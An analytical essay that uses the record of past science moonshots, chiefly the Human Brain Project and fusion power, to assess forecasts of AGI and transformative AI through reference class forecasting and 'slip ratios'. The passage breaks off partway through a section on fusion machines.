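# What the record of scientific moonshots says about forecasts of transformative AI

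## The argument from past science programmes

A scientific moonshot is a publicly announced, heavily funded research programme with an ambitious goal and a target date. The name comes from the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969 and met its deadline. Other programmes have done worse. No fusion reactor yet produces electricity for sale, no computer runs a working copy of a human brain, and the sequencing of the human genome did not bring the quick cures that some of its champions had promised. People who doubt that very powerful AI is near often cite these cases, because the heads of AI companies now also announce ambitious goals with near dates.

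Those dates usually refer to one of two things. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put forward this second idea in 2016. Such an effect may come years after AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large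 effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the sceptics' argument runs as follows.

1. Leaders of large science programmes usually promise too much, too soon.
2. Leaders of AI companies are making promises of the same kind.
3. How past promises of a kind turned out is evidence about new ones, unless the new ones differ in some way that matters.
4. So a forecaster should move the AI leaders' dates later, or give them less weight.

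Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, two professors of business studies, argued this way in "Why A.I. Moonshots Miss", a Slate essay of May 2021 that The Wire Science reprinted. They compared the early predictions of human-level AI with the neuroscientist Henry Markram's claim in a 2009 talk that his group would simulate the human brain within a decade, and with the money that the European Union later promised to his Human Brain Project. They concluded that most moonshots fail, and cited fusion, synthetic fuels, supersonic flight and maglev trains. Successful technologies, they argued, start in some small use and spread as they get cheaper. Transistors went into hearing aids before computers, for example, and solar cells powered satellites long before they powered houses.

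Funk and Smith's essay lists failures but gives no count of the programmes they considered, so a reader cannot tell how many they passed over. They also describe a moonshot as an effort with little chance of a quick payoff, and Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost*, which takes up the essay, uses the word to mean prophecies "statistically likely to fail". On that definition, the claim that moonshots fail is true whatever happened, and Apollo was not a moonshot. Defining a moonshot only by its announcement, money, goal and date would leave the outcome open.

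The other weakness is that some of their AI examples have aged badly. Funk and Smith quoted a structural biologist who found it "laughable" that anyone thought protein folding was solved. Two months after their essay appeared, DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body, and the work received a Nobel Prize in 2024, as Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* recounts. This case does not refute a claim about most programmes, but it shows the risk of counting an unfinished programme as a failure.

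In *Only a Constellation of Stars*, Reid (2026), a co-founder of the Regeneron Genetics Center, makes a more recent version of the argument from inside genome medicine. The essay criticises Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for saying that the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs will "solve all disease". Reid presents this as the latest in 55 years of cure-all promises from respected institutions. By Reid's account, none came true, though most led to real but rather mundane progress. The essay offers Reid's own centre as the better model. Reid has an interest in that comparison, but it is still useful, because outsiders can check whether the centre did what it promised at its launch in 2014, which was to help define disease targets and improve drug development. Reid attributes the difference to incentives rather than to anyone's character.

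That AI leaders do make large promises is easy to document. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects several dated ones:

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2011 gave even odds of AGI by 2028.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in "a few thousand days".
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said a month later that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later.
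- Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030.

Amodei has since conceded part of the sceptics' case. In August 2026 posts quoted by Transformer, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

It is less clear whether these are promises "of the same kind" as Markram's. Like the earlier promises, they come from people who lead large, expensive efforts and need others to believe in them. But Legg gave a probability and Amodei a range, and a simple tally of hits and misses would treat both as deadlines.

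### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The inference from past promises to new ones rests on psychological research unrelated to AI. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term *planning fallacy* for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many schedules before. Wishful thinking accounts for some of this error, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that it often appears even when people are penalized for guessing too low.

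Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is partly arithmetical. A building is ready on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one by one dismisses each, though the chance of at least one may be large. If a job has ten independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of running to time, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent. They say that adding slack to the schedule seldom solves the problem, because the planner starts from the original date and does not move far enough from it.

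Kahneman and Tversky proposed using a different sort of information. A forecaster can study the parts, staff and likely obstacles of the project at hand, or ask how long similar projects usually take. They called these the internal and external approaches, and later writers call them the *inside view* and the *outside view*. Similar past cases form the *reference class*, and the share of them with a given outcome is the *base rate*.

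*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members wrote down estimates of how long the work would take, which ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert answered that about 40 per cent of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. This team looked no better than those had. The members carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the curriculum.

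The expert had known all this when writing down a figure with everyone else, but no one had asked about it. The answer included both a typical duration and a large chance of never finishing, and pushing a date back accounts only for the duration.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a routine called *reference class forecasting*. It has three steps:

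1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

British transport planners were the first to use it. Flyvbjerg had figures from 172 completed road projects, and four-fifths of them had exceeded their budgets by no more than 32 per cent. So if engineers expect a motorway to cost £100 million and the government wants to be 80 per cent sure of staying within budget, it should set aside £132 million. If it will accept a 50 per cent chance of an overrun, £115 million is enough. Managers may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence, not just confidence, that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did.

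The motorway sum keeps the engineers' estimate and scales it up. That makes sense when the estimate carries real information, as an engineer's does: a road costed at £200 million will nearly always cost more than one costed at £100 million. Kahneman and Tversky had a rule for cases where the expert's estimate is a weaker guide:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (expert's estimate − class average)

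Here *r* is the correlation between such estimates and what later happened. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If *r* is 0.6, the corrected figure is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. If *r* is zero, the corrected figure is just the average. "Move the date later" and "give the date less weight" are therefore different advice. Moving the date later makes sense if a speaker's dates run early but still track the difficulty of the task. If the dates don't track it, a forecaster should mostly ignore them, and then has no reason to think that the truth lies just a little later.

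Kahneman and Tversky were cautious about applying the outside view to inventions. They considered some problems essentially unique, with hardly any past cases to learn from, and one of their examples was predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the outside view to forecast a cure for cancer, let alone AGI. Sarma and colleagues likewise think that historical analogies are of limited value for something without precedent, and Flyvbjerg grants that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky did offer a partial solution. Projects in different technologies may have very different absolute costs but comparable percentage overruns, because the overrun reflects how realistic the planners were, and planners everywhere have much the same failings.

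### Forecasts, goals and conditional plans

People who name a date may be doing quite different things. A *forecast* states what the speaker thinks will happen, ideally with a probability. Legg, for example, forecast a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, that will prove little, because the forecast gave that outcome a 50 per cent chance too. Only a run of forecasts can show that someone's dates come too early.

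A *goal* is what people will try to do. Managers often set goals they expect to miss, to make everyone work faster, so a missed goal shows that the effort fell short but not that anybody believed the date. It is evidence of bad forecasting only if the leaders also told funders or the public that they would meet it.

Some forecasts are *plans conditional on funding*, which describe what will follow if the money comes. "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," Altman wrote in September 2025. That claim will remain untested unless someone devotes that much computing power to the task. Transformer puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts already, but most of that capacity does other work, so Altman could fairly reply that the condition is still unmet, and he also hedged with "maybe". Scoring such plans as plain failures is unfair to people who did not get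 their money, but leaving them all out spares the people who made the boldest pitches from scrutiny.

Conditional plans also raise the question of honesty. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, in which planners fool themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. Optimism bias explains more when little depends on the estimate, and misrepresentation explains more when projects compete for scarce money, as when cities bid for railway grants. An AI company raising billions of dollars looks more like the city than like Kahneman's curriculum team. Both kinds of planner promise too much, but a sincere optimist will welcome better data, while a promoter who knows that officials will add a third to every budget can cancel that correction by first cutting the estimate by a quarter.

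### Scoring a promise

To pool promises from fields as different as fusion and genetics, a forecaster has to record the same facts about each promise: who made it, when they made it, when it was due, what kind of claim it was, and what happened.

Some things are easier to promise than others, so the kind of claim matters. A *deliverable claim* is a promise to produce a defined object, such as a genome sequence, a brain atlas or a Moon landing. A *capability claim* is a promise that a system will reach some level of performance, such as fusion ignition or a working brain simulation. An *impact claim* is a promise of effects in the world, such as cures, lower death rates or commercial power. Predictions of AGI are capability claims, and predictions of transformative AI are impact claims.

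A single line of work can do well on one measure and poorly on another. DeepMind's protein structures were a major advance in capability, but according to Transformer, no drug promoted as an AI discovery had reached the market as of August 2026. Part of the delay is unrelated to intelligence, because doctors have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission that long.

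The *slip ratio* measures delay as the time a goal took divided by the time promised, so a goal met on time scores 1. For a goal that nobody has reached, the time elapsed so far gives a lower bound. Markram's promise is an example. He told the TED audience in 2009, "We can do it within 10 years." Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* noted on the tenth anniversary that it had not happened, and it still has not. The table compares his promise with an invented case.

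| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary laboratory director: the full genome of a crop | 2000 | 2010 | Deliverable | Done in 2015 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Henry Markram: a simulation of the human brain | 2009 | 2019 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 17 ÷ 10 = 1.7 |

By the same measure Kahneman's curriculum team, at eight years against 18 to 30 months, scores between 3.2 and 5.3.

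One problem with this measure is that unmet goals have no final ratio, so an average over finished goals alone makes the record look better than it is, just as the curriculum expert's estimate would have if he had left out the 40 per cent of teams that gave up. A median is safer if fewer than half the goals are still open and the open ones are long overdue, because it depends only on the order of the ratios. The ratio is also more sensitive to delay when the promise is short. A two-year delay gives a one-year promise a ratio of 3 and a twenty-year promise a ratio of 1.1. A promise that is not yet due, such as Hassabis's 2030, can't be scored. Altman's "few thousand days" may never get a clear score, because it could mean 2,000 days from September 2024, which ends in early 2030, or 5,000 days, which ends in 2038.

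### The missing data

Flyvbjerg's second step needs outcomes from a good number of comparable projects, which road builders have. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, an appendix to a 2021 report on AI timelines, Open Philanthropy research analyst Tom Davidson wrote that one would ideally collect data on how often scientific fields with ambitious goals succeed. The appendix instead lists successes, among them the atomic bomb, antibiotics, the periodic table and the Moon landing, which Davidson used as an "intuition pump" for a rough estimate of the chance of AGI. Davidson acknowledged that the items were chosen because they succeeded and that the list omits many failed efforts.

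Funk and Smith's list of failures has the same flaw in reverse. Davidson's list is also of limited use for studying deadlines, because it records how long each advance took but not how long anyone had promised it would take. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and supplied 80 per cent of American power by 1860, but no promoter in 1712 had named a date for that, so there is no slip ratio to calculate. Sarma and colleagues found a similar gap in AI, where too few forecasts have come due for anyone to check how well calibrated the forecasters are. A fair count has to start with announcements made before anyone knew the result and follow each one to its outcome.

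## Simulating and mapping the brain

When Henry Markram made his ten-year promise to the TED audience in 2009, he was directing the Blue Brain Project, which built computer models of brain tissue at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He added that if the project succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

The promise did rest on real work. Markram (2009), in *A brain in a supercomputer*, described a four-year effort to model the neocortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre across in the brain's outer layer. Markram saw the column as a unit that evolution had copied repeatedly. His team recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of rat neurons, then built a virtual column from about 10,000 digital versions. Where the branches of two cells crossed, they could form a *synapse*, the junction through which one neuron signals to another.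 A few established equations described how each cell collected signals and fired. Markram estimated that each neuron needed about as much computing power as a laptop provides, so a column needed 10,000 laptops or one IBM supercomputer. When the team gave the column a simulated electrical pulse, activity spread through it and oscillated, much as it does in slices of living brain.

A chart in Markram (2012), published in Scientific American, made simulating a human brain look like a matter of adding computing power. Titled "More Computer = More Brain", it ran from a single neuron in 2005 to one column in 2008, 100 columns in 2011, a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain, 1,000 times larger than the rodent's, in 2023. Its two axes were computer memory and computer speed, and neither reflected how much was known about the brain.

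Blue Brain fell behind the chart, which had set 2014 as the date for the whole rodent brain. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (Yong, 2019) recounts that Blue Brain released a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons in 2015. Markram's article had put the rat brain at 200 million neurons, so the simulation covered about one in 6,700.

### The Human Brain Project

By then Markram had won a much larger budget. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project and a graphene project as the two winners of a research competition, each to receive up to €1 billion over ten years. The brain proposal, submitted in October 2012, aimed to build a new computing infrastructure for neuroscience, medicine and computing, "and ultimately to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities (Human Brain Project, 2013).

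The dates came from officials as well as from Markram. In the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014), Daniel Pasini, a European Commission officer who followed the project, said that six computing platforms would open to outside researchers within 30 months of the start in October 2013. They would be "designed to allow" scientists to simulate a complete mouse brain by 2020 and a complete human brain by 2024. That wording was careful, because a platform can be designed for a simulation that nobody ever manages to run. Markram was less careful and was still saying that the project could simulate a human brain, cell by cell, within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. A neuroscientist outside the project told the magazine that the project might never have won the money with a more modest goal.

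The project was in trouble within a year. Its executive committee, made up of Markram and two colleagues, cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience (the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour), and a network of 18 laboratories left. In an open letter to the European Commission in July 2014, neuroscientists called the project badly conceived and badly run, and threatened to boycott it. Almost 800 eventually signed. Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that a Commission review panel then echoed some of their concerns. In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the executive committee, which removed Markram from the leadership. In its report the following month, a mediation committee recommended first that the project choose concrete long-term objectives it could achieve in the time available.

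From then on the Human Brain Project concentrated on software and data for other researchers. The six platforms opened in 2016 and later merged into a single service called EBRAINS. When the funding ended in September 2023, the project had not simulated a whole human brain.

Markram told Yong in 2019 that political resistance had slowed the work considerably. He could also cite a funding shortfall, since the project received €607 million of the promised €1 billion. But the shortfall explains less than it appears to, because only half of the billion was for the core project, as slides published by FLAG-ERA (2017), a network of European research funders, show. The other half was for "partnering projects" that other groups would run alongside it. The 2009 promise also included no condition about funding.

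### Why nobody built the simulation

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and critics were already objecting in 2012 that nobody could measure how they were all connected. Markram agreed, but he argued that a developing fetus builds its brain by following rules. If scientists could work out those rules from samples of tissue, a supercomputer could apply them to fill in the rest.

It was a reasonable idea, and Blue Brain's column had used a version of it. But researchers have to measure enough tissue to find the rules, and then measure more to check whether the tissue the rules generate resembles real tissue. An error in a rule about how two types of cell connect would recur throughout the model. The project's planning documents stated that earlier research had already produced most of the data the project needed, but Haueis and Slaby report in *Brain in the Shell* that most neuroscientists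 thought the data were largely missing.

The project was also poorly placed to fill the gap. It planned to collect selected data on mouse and human brains, but Pasini described it as "feeding mainly on data produced by other projects". In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, a review of a decade of neuroscience, Mineault (2026) considers this a more basic fault than the quarrels over management. Many of the tools for measuring the inner details of neurons did not exist yet, and the consortium never intended to do the measuring.

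Computing power, by contrast, arrived about when Markram expected. He had said that simulating a human brain would require an exascale machine, one that performs a quintillion operations per second, and that the first would appear around 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached that speed in 2022. If computers had been the only obstacle, the chart would have been off by about two years.

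Even complete wiring data might not have been enough to simulate a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s, yet Yong notes that even this animal is hard to model. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts, how that strength changes with experience, or how chemicals diffusing through the tissue affect the cells. If the worm is a guide, the first complete map of a brain will probably come long before a simulation that behaves like one.

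The other difficulty was that people did not agree on what a successful simulation would do. Markram offered very different tests over the years. In 2009 he said the simulated brain would talk to an audience. In 2012 he wrote that a model of a newborn's brain would have to match a real baby's abilities, including its grasp of the numbers one, two and three but not higher ones. Later he said he had never intended the simulation to do much, and that scientists would use it to test hypotheses without experimenting on animals.

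Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist whom Yong interviewed, thought the last of these was circular, because a simulation accurate enough to test ideas about the brain would already have to contain most of the right ideas. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who models how brains combine sight and sound, told Yong that a few hundred thousand neurons were enough for her purposes and that it was not clear what 70 billion would add.

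Scientists inside the project replied by comparing brain simulation to weather forecasting, in which simulating physics at the scale of a neighbourhood produces useful predictions for the whole globe. They argued that only a large simulation could show how the behaviour of cells gives rise to the behaviour of an animal. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, objected that a brain exists to take in information about the world and to move a body, so a simulated brain without eyes or limbs would leave out its purpose. Weather forecasters also have the advantage of finding out the next day whether they were right.

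Later work has not settled the argument in the project's favour. In an assessment quoted by Mineault, the journal eLife called the results of a recent paper from the collaboration solid but said that "a much smaller portion of the model" would probably have produced them.

In *A Brain for Europe*, Mahfoud (2026), a sociologist at the University of Essex, treats disagreement among neuroscientists as central to the story of the Human Brain Project. An excerpt from the book, *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project*, recounts how Mahfoud followed the project from 2014 to 2023 and spent six months in Markram's laboratory. Neuroscientists study different levels of the brain with different methods and disagree about which level matters, and the project tried to unite them around one model. Markram blames his colleagues, and told Scientific American that some of them "were not ready to be united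 under a single vision". Whoever is at fault, a programme takes on extra risk when it depends on scientists agreeing about something they have never agreed about.

It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to bad management and how much to missing data. The change of leadership in 2015 doesn't settle the question. The project ran for eight more years without producing a simulated brain, but the new managers had changed the goal and never really attempted the original one. Still, no management could have met Markram's dates without the missing data, which is probably the more useful lesson for a forecaster.

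### The Commission's verdict

The European Commission's own assessment is much more favourable. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), written by a panel of five outside experts, credits the project with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and a lasting research infrastructure, EBRAINS. When the project closed, EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users at some 1,500 institutions. The project exceeded its targets on 9 of 15 performance indicators, and in 2024 the Commission granted another €38 million to develop EBRAINS until 2026.

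Some of this is substantial science. The best example is the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas. To make it, researchers cut post-mortem brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, photographed every section and assembled the images in three dimensions. Because the brains came from several people, the atlas's more than 200 maps can show how likely a given spot is to belong to a given area. The project also developed computer models of individual patients' brains, which may help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. The EPINOV trial recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether the models make surgery more successful. Its results were not yet available when the panel finished writing in July 2024.

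The panel reached a favourable verdict partly because it took the infrastructure as the project's objective. That objective predates the simulation's failure, since the 2012 proposal promised an infrastructure, and the platforms opened roughly on time. But the same sentence of the proposal also promised "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Pipa and colleagues quote that line in their history of the project but omit it when they summarise the project's aims. The indicators covered the project's performance and the use of EBRAINS, and the project most clearly exceeded its targets for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or gave it data and models. None of the indicators measured whether anyone had simulated a brain. The panel says that linking the smallest parts of the brain to behaviour is "still in its early phase".

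Yong and the panel can both be right, because the project met a claim about what it would deliver and missed one about the capability it would achieve. A forecaster who gives the project a single score has to choose between these claims, and that choice determines the score. It is better to write down the claims before reading anyone's evaluation, and then score each one separately.

### Programmes that promised maps

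The atlas, a map of the brain, was one of the Human Brain Project's clearest successes. Other programmes that promised to map the brain also did better than the one that promised to simulate it.

Mineault's evidence for this comes from *The Future of the Brain*, a collection of essays published in November 2014 whose editors invited readers to check its claims a decade later. Two chapters describe plans by the Allen Institute, a private research centre in Seattle, to catalogue neurons by their genes, shape and electrical properties, trace the connections between cell types and brain areas, and record how neurons in sensory areas respond to stimuli. Mineault finds that the institute carried out these plans and that the datasets are free to download. He concludes that a detailed plan can usually succeed if it has money and an organisation to carry it out.

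This is encouraging, but many of the book's contributors were planning or running the projects they wrote about. They were partly describing work already under way, which makes them a poor sample of people who forecast science. The Human Brain Project also had a detailed roadmap, a budget, an organisation and a chapter in the same book, so a plan and money cannot explain the difference between the two.

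A more likely explanation is that partial success is more useful in mapping than in simulation. Researchers can immediately use an atlas with 90% of the cell types, but a simulation with 90% of the necessary detail might not behave like a brain at all. Mapping projects can also change their methods without changing what they promised to deliver. Mineault observes that tool-building projects often succeeded by identifying a capability worth having, even when the method first proposed for it did not work out.

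The largest of these efforts is the US BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2014 to develop better tools for studying the brain. It was expected to cost $3 billion over ten years, according to the science review Inference. That is several times what the Human Brain Project received, so money may account for some of the difference in results. The initiative's director, John Ngai, told Scientific American that big science is "not always about moonshots", especially when the steps towards a goal are uncertain. One of the initiative's main products is a census of brain cells, which Ngai says in the Society for Neuroscience's *BRAIN Initiative Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary* no single research group could have produced.

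Progress on wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, has been slower but steady. Researchers typically make one by cutting tissue into thousands of slices, imaging each with an electron microscope, and using software to follow every neuron from slice to slice while people correct its mistakes. In 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire released the complete diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. According to the BRAIN Initiative (2024), in May of that year researchers it funded produced what was then the most detailed reconstruction of a piece of human brain tissue. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. A simulation needs such recordings for comparison, and the Human Brain Project had nothing like them when it began.

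Complete wiring diagrams of mouse and human brains are still a long way off. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the MICrONS sample. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* (2025) describes a full list of the human brain's cell types as the next milestone and a human wiring diagram as a future goal. Newer methods may speed up this work. PRISM, which Mineault's 2026 review illustrates, labels neurons with DNA barcodes to make them easier to tell apart, and physically expands the tissue to make fine detail easier to see. Nobody has yet turned a map of a mammal's brain into a working emulation of it.

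Good maps of the brain have not quickly led to cures either. Mineault lists translating neuroscience into treatments among the things that "continue to be hard", so the success of the mapping programmes is little help in judging claims about impact.

He also concludes that people are "very bad at predicting exponential technology", meaning technology whose performance keeps multiplying. The assumption about computers in Markram's chart held up fairly well, but the chart was wrong about what those computers would make possible. Sceptics also misjudged the timing. The afterword to the 2014 book, written as a time traveller's recollections, describes inaccurate simulations causing a loss of public support in the 2020s. The critics were right about the direction, but the backlash came several years earlier than that and forced Markram out within months of the book's publication.

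### Scoring the claims

The table below leaves out the Allen Institute because Mineault's review shows that its datasets exist but not whether they came on time. It also leaves out the BRAIN Initiative, because a budget is not a promise about results. The table counts a simulation as finished only if it covers the whole brain in the cellular detail that Markram described. Under Pasini's literal wording, a platform "designed to allow" such a simulation might meet the goal even if the simulation itself was never produced.

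Five of the six rows concern the same unfinished work, so a forecaster who pools them with cases from other fields should not count them as five independent failures. The ratio of 7 for the rodent brain is high partly because the deadline was short. Markram and the Commission kept naming new dates for the same goal, and the later dates have lower ratios mainly because they passed more recently.

| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
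|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: a simulated human brain | 2009 | 2019 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 17 ÷ 10 = 1.7 |
| Markram's chart: a complete rodent brain | 2012 | 2014 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 14 ÷ 2 = 7 |
| Markram's chart: a complete human brain | 2012 | 2023 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 14 ÷ 11 = 1.3 |
| Human Brain Project: six platforms open to researchers | 2013 | April 2016 | Deliverable | Opened in 2016 | About 1 |
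| Pasini, European Commission: a simulated mouse brain | 2014 | 2020 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 12 ÷ 6 = 2 |
| Pasini, European Commission: a simulated human brain | 2014 | 2024 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 |

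## Fusion power

Physicists have predicted dates for fusion power since the 1950s. So many of those dates have passed that people in the field joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The record includes forecasts by individuals, a government plan with a different date for each budget, a goal that Congress wrote into law, and construction schedules for several machines.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Most reactor designs heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas of electrically charged particles, and no solid container can hold it. A *tokamak* uses magnets to hold it inside a ring-shaped chamber. The main alternative is to fire lasers at a small pellet of fuel, which collapses and burns before it flies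 apart.

### What fusion has to achieve

A fusion machine first has to release more energy than its operators put into the fuel, which means that the ratio of the two, the *plasma gain*, must exceed 1. A power station also has to make more electricity than it uses. That takes a much higher plasma gain, because the station loses energy both in heating the plasma with electricity and in turning heat back into electricity. If half the electricity reaches the plasma as heat, and the station converts 40 per cent of all the heat that comes out into electricity, it needs a plasma gain of 4 to power itself. At a gain of 20, it could sell about three units of electricity for every unit it used. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, put the likely minimum for practical power at about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for laser machines. Finally, the electricity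 has to be cheap enough for people to buy it.

The gap between the first two thresholds is large. John Holdren, a physicist who was Barack Obama's science adviser, gives an example in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026). In late 2023 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, produced fusion power equal to about 33 per cent of the heating power that went into its plasma. That fusion power would have generated only about 7 megawatts of electricity, a seventieth of the roughly 500 megawatts the whole machine was drawing. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has exceeded a plasma gain of 1, but Holdren estimates that its best shot could have yielded only an eightieth of the electricity it consumed.

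Holdren thinks the problems after breakeven are not much easier than breakeven itself. Fast neutrons weaken the reactor's structure and make its metal radioactive, so operators might have to replace parts often. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so a plant would have to breed its own from lithium. A laser plant would need about ten shots a second, while the National Ignition Facility manages two a day at best, and its fuel pellets would have to cost a few cents instead of about $10,000. Fusion fuel would be cheap, but so is the fuel for ordinary nuclear power, where most of the cost is in building and maintaining the plant.

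### Predictions from 1955 to 1980

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, made the best-known early prediction. He told a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955 that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. He added that this would solve the world's energy problems permanently, so he can hardly have meant a laboratory experiment. Laboratories had produced small amounts of fusion in hot plasma well before 1975, but that fulfils his prediction only on a generous reading.

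David Rose, a fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more careful. In February 1968, Science News reported his view that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid, which gives a date between 1993 and 2003 (Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*). The magazine's headline, "Power within 30 years", left out the "could" and the "might" and shortened the total by up to five years.

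In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, avoided naming a single date. Its planners drew up five budgets for magnetic fusion and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration power plant. Fusion researchers still pass around a chart based on the plan, with these dates:

- 1990 with the largest budget the programme could usefully spend;
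- 1993 with an accelerated programme;
- 1998 with an aggressive one;
- 2005 with moderate growth;
- no date at all if spending stayed level, because the planners thought that such a programme might never produce a plant.

Actual spending later fell below even the level budget.

Congress adopted a date anyway in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. The act permitted spending but did not provide the money, and neither did later budgets. No country has a demonstration plant.

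### If the money never came

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on underfunding. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, writes that for much of its history the field "was funded at a sub-critical level". Budgets rose during the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when energy prices fell in the late 1980s, and the programme then stagnated for twenty years. Paz-Soldan directs Columbia University's fusion centre and is asking for more money, but the budget history supports his basic point.

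On a strict reading, the fusion planners were not wrong, because their forecast depended on funding that never came and so was never tested. They also considered a budget that never rose, which is close to what happened, and promised nothing in that case. This counts in their favour, but only slightly, because there would also be no plant if fusion were so hard that no budget could have met their dates.

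A forecaster who wants to know when fusion power will arrive still has good reason to count the plan as a miss. A project needs money, and assuming that the money will come is a case of the planning fallacy. Four of the plan's five budgets required Congress to spend more on fusion, in most cases for many years. Someone in 1976 could have asked how often Congress does that for a technology with no customers. A reader who took 1998 or 2005 as the likely date without asking that would have been badly wrong.

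The reason Congress cut funding also matters. Paz-Soldan's account implies that Congress lost interest because oil became cheap, in which case the cuts are little evidence of whether the physicists understood their task. But if Congress lost patience with slow results, the planners' technical optimism helped cause the cuts, and the planners can't use them as an excuse. Both reasons probably played a part, and it would be hard to separate them now.

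The practical solution is to record the 1976 dates as void when assessing whether fusion scientists can judge their own technology, and as misses when estimating how long the world waits for things that scientists have promised. A forecaster shouldn't switch between the two scores according to which conclusion looks better, and should treat conditional promises from other fields in the same way.

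### Two machines that did get money

Large fusion machines that governments did pay for offer a rough test of the funding explanation, and the clearest case is the National Ignition Facility, which the US government built mainly for research on nuclear weapons. In 2006 the laboratory began a campaign to achieve *ignition*, which it came to define as getting more fusion energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers delivered to it. It aimed to succeed by the end of September 2012. It missed that date, and the government kept paying. On 5 December 2022, about ten years late, the lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a pellet, which released about 3. Progress after that was quick, and by April 2025 the best shot had released 8.6 megajoules, according to the Belfer Center note.

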